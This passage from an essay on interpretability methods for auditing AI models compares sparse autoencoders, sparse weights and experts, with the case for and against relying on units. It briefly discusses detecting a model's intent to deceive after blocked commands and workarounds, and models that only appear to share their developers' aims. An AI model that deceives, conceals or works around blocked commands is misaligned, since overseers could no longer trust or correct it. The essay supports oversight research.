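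This use of latents avoids the problem of rare properties, because the investigators already knew that something had gone wrong. Suppose the model intended to deceive in half of such episodes, and a latent was active in 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The model would then have intended to deceive in 99.9% of the episodes the latent flagged. But 0.1% is the false-alarm rate on ordinary text, and it is the wrong rate to use here because all the episodes involve blocked commands and workarounds, which might activate a concealment latent whatever the model intends. If the false-alarm rate were 30%, the model would have intended to deceive in only 75% of the flagged episodes. The most informative comparison would be with episodes in which the model took a similar action openly or by mistake.

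Anthropic also monitored the model's activations on many transcripts from training, where rare behavior and false alarms are again a problem. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card, adds that the SAE covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and was trained using a snapshot of the model. The SAE therefore can't show what the model computes in other layers, and its labels may not fit later versions. The notes also mention that the investigators used gradients to estimate which latents affected the output, which provides a partial causal check.

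### What each design offers an auditor

The designs differ in what an auditor has to trust and in who has to pay for them.

| Design | Advantage for an auditor | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP units, usually gated | Already present in the model | Many respond to unrelated features | No extra training |
| Competing units | The model computes with the units the auditor reads | Weak activations, if later steps enlarge them | In the Sparse Transformer, eight times as many units for the same loss |
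| Sparse weights | Few connections to trace | Some units still have several roles | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, and about a day of work per circuit |
| Experts | Few enough to label | One label covers many units | No extra training if the model already has experts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Fit existing models | A remainder without labels, and latents that vary between runs | Another network to train for every layer studied |

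When the selective units are part of the model, an auditor doesn't have to rely on a second network to interpret it. Ablating a unit changes the model's own computation, whereas the effect of ablating an SAE latent depends on how well the SAE decomposes the activations. But an outside auditor can't add sparse weights to a finished model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that weight-sparse models are unlikely to match the most capable ones.

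SAEs avoid this problem, but they require training, and Herbst and colleagues describe the computation needed to cover every layer as massive. Developers also update models more often than they train new SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues applied an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to versions of the model they had trained further, so the SAE might have had no latent specific to a behavior they added.

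Labeling experts takes much less work than labeling units. OLMoE has 1,024 experts and about a million units, so an auditor could label the experts first and then examine the 1,024 units inside the most relevant one, which comes to about 2,000 components instead of a million. This works only if the labels lead the auditor to the right expert, which is uncertain when they describe only an expert's largest contributions. Ablating a whole expert also removes every function it has, so it is an imprecise test of any one function.

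### The case for relying on units

An auditor can show that a network does something without understanding the whole network. Suppose a company claims that its model ignores gender when giving career advice. If changing the unit that represents gender changes the advice in the expected direction, on many new examples and with realistic activations, the claim is false, whatever the unexamined part of the network does. A probe that detects gender would be weaker evidence, because it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

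Units can also help auditors find things they didn't think to look for. A probe needs labeled examples, and auditors may have no examples of a new model concealing something. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, a flaw they might have missed without the latent. Correcting it probably helped the ordinary probe too, so their comparison understates what the SAE contributed. The team has lowered the priority of SAE research but still considers SAEs useful for exploring mysterious failures.

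A latent can be more accurate than the labels people use to test it. In a standard dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar but often differed from the labels. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a probe on all the activations did, perhaps because a classifier with a single input is less able to learn mistakes in its training labels.

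Barez and colleagues add that tests of behavior alone do not reliably catch failures such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Even incomplete evidence from inside the network is valuable, because it can reveal reasons for suspicion that the model's answers would not show.

### The case against

So far, simpler methods have done better than units at both kinds of task, with probes better at detecting a named property and varied prompting better at finding an unnamed one. The discoveries about datasets did not require SAEs either. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same kinds of flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the examples it scored highest. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe repeatedly being misled by promising results that disappeared once they built a strong baseline. The comparisons may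 also overstate how well all the methods work, because researchers implanted the behaviors with narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make them easier to find than behaviors that emerge on their own.

A more serious worry is that auditors will spend their time on units with clear labels and neglect the unreadable ones. A report full of clear labels looks thorough, but a design can improve the labels by moving some features elsewhere, as may happen with weak activations in SoLU models. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

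Overestimating coverage can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous behavior, and that the readable units would reveal the behavior 60% of the time if it were present. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the model has the behavior falls to 4.3%. An auditor who believes the readable units would reveal it 95% of the time will put the chance at 0.6%, about an eighth of the true figure.

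There is some evidence that tools can distract investigators. One tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment changed the target's activations to make it more honest. With this tool, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, because targets often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. The tool doesn't use selective units, and the investigator was a small language model rather than an experienced person. But the result shows that information from inside a network can make an audit worse, even when the investigator could ignore it.

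In a completeness test, the auditor ablates all the labeled gender units and checks whether the model's career advice still differs between men and women. If it does, some unlabeled part of the model encodes the user's gender.
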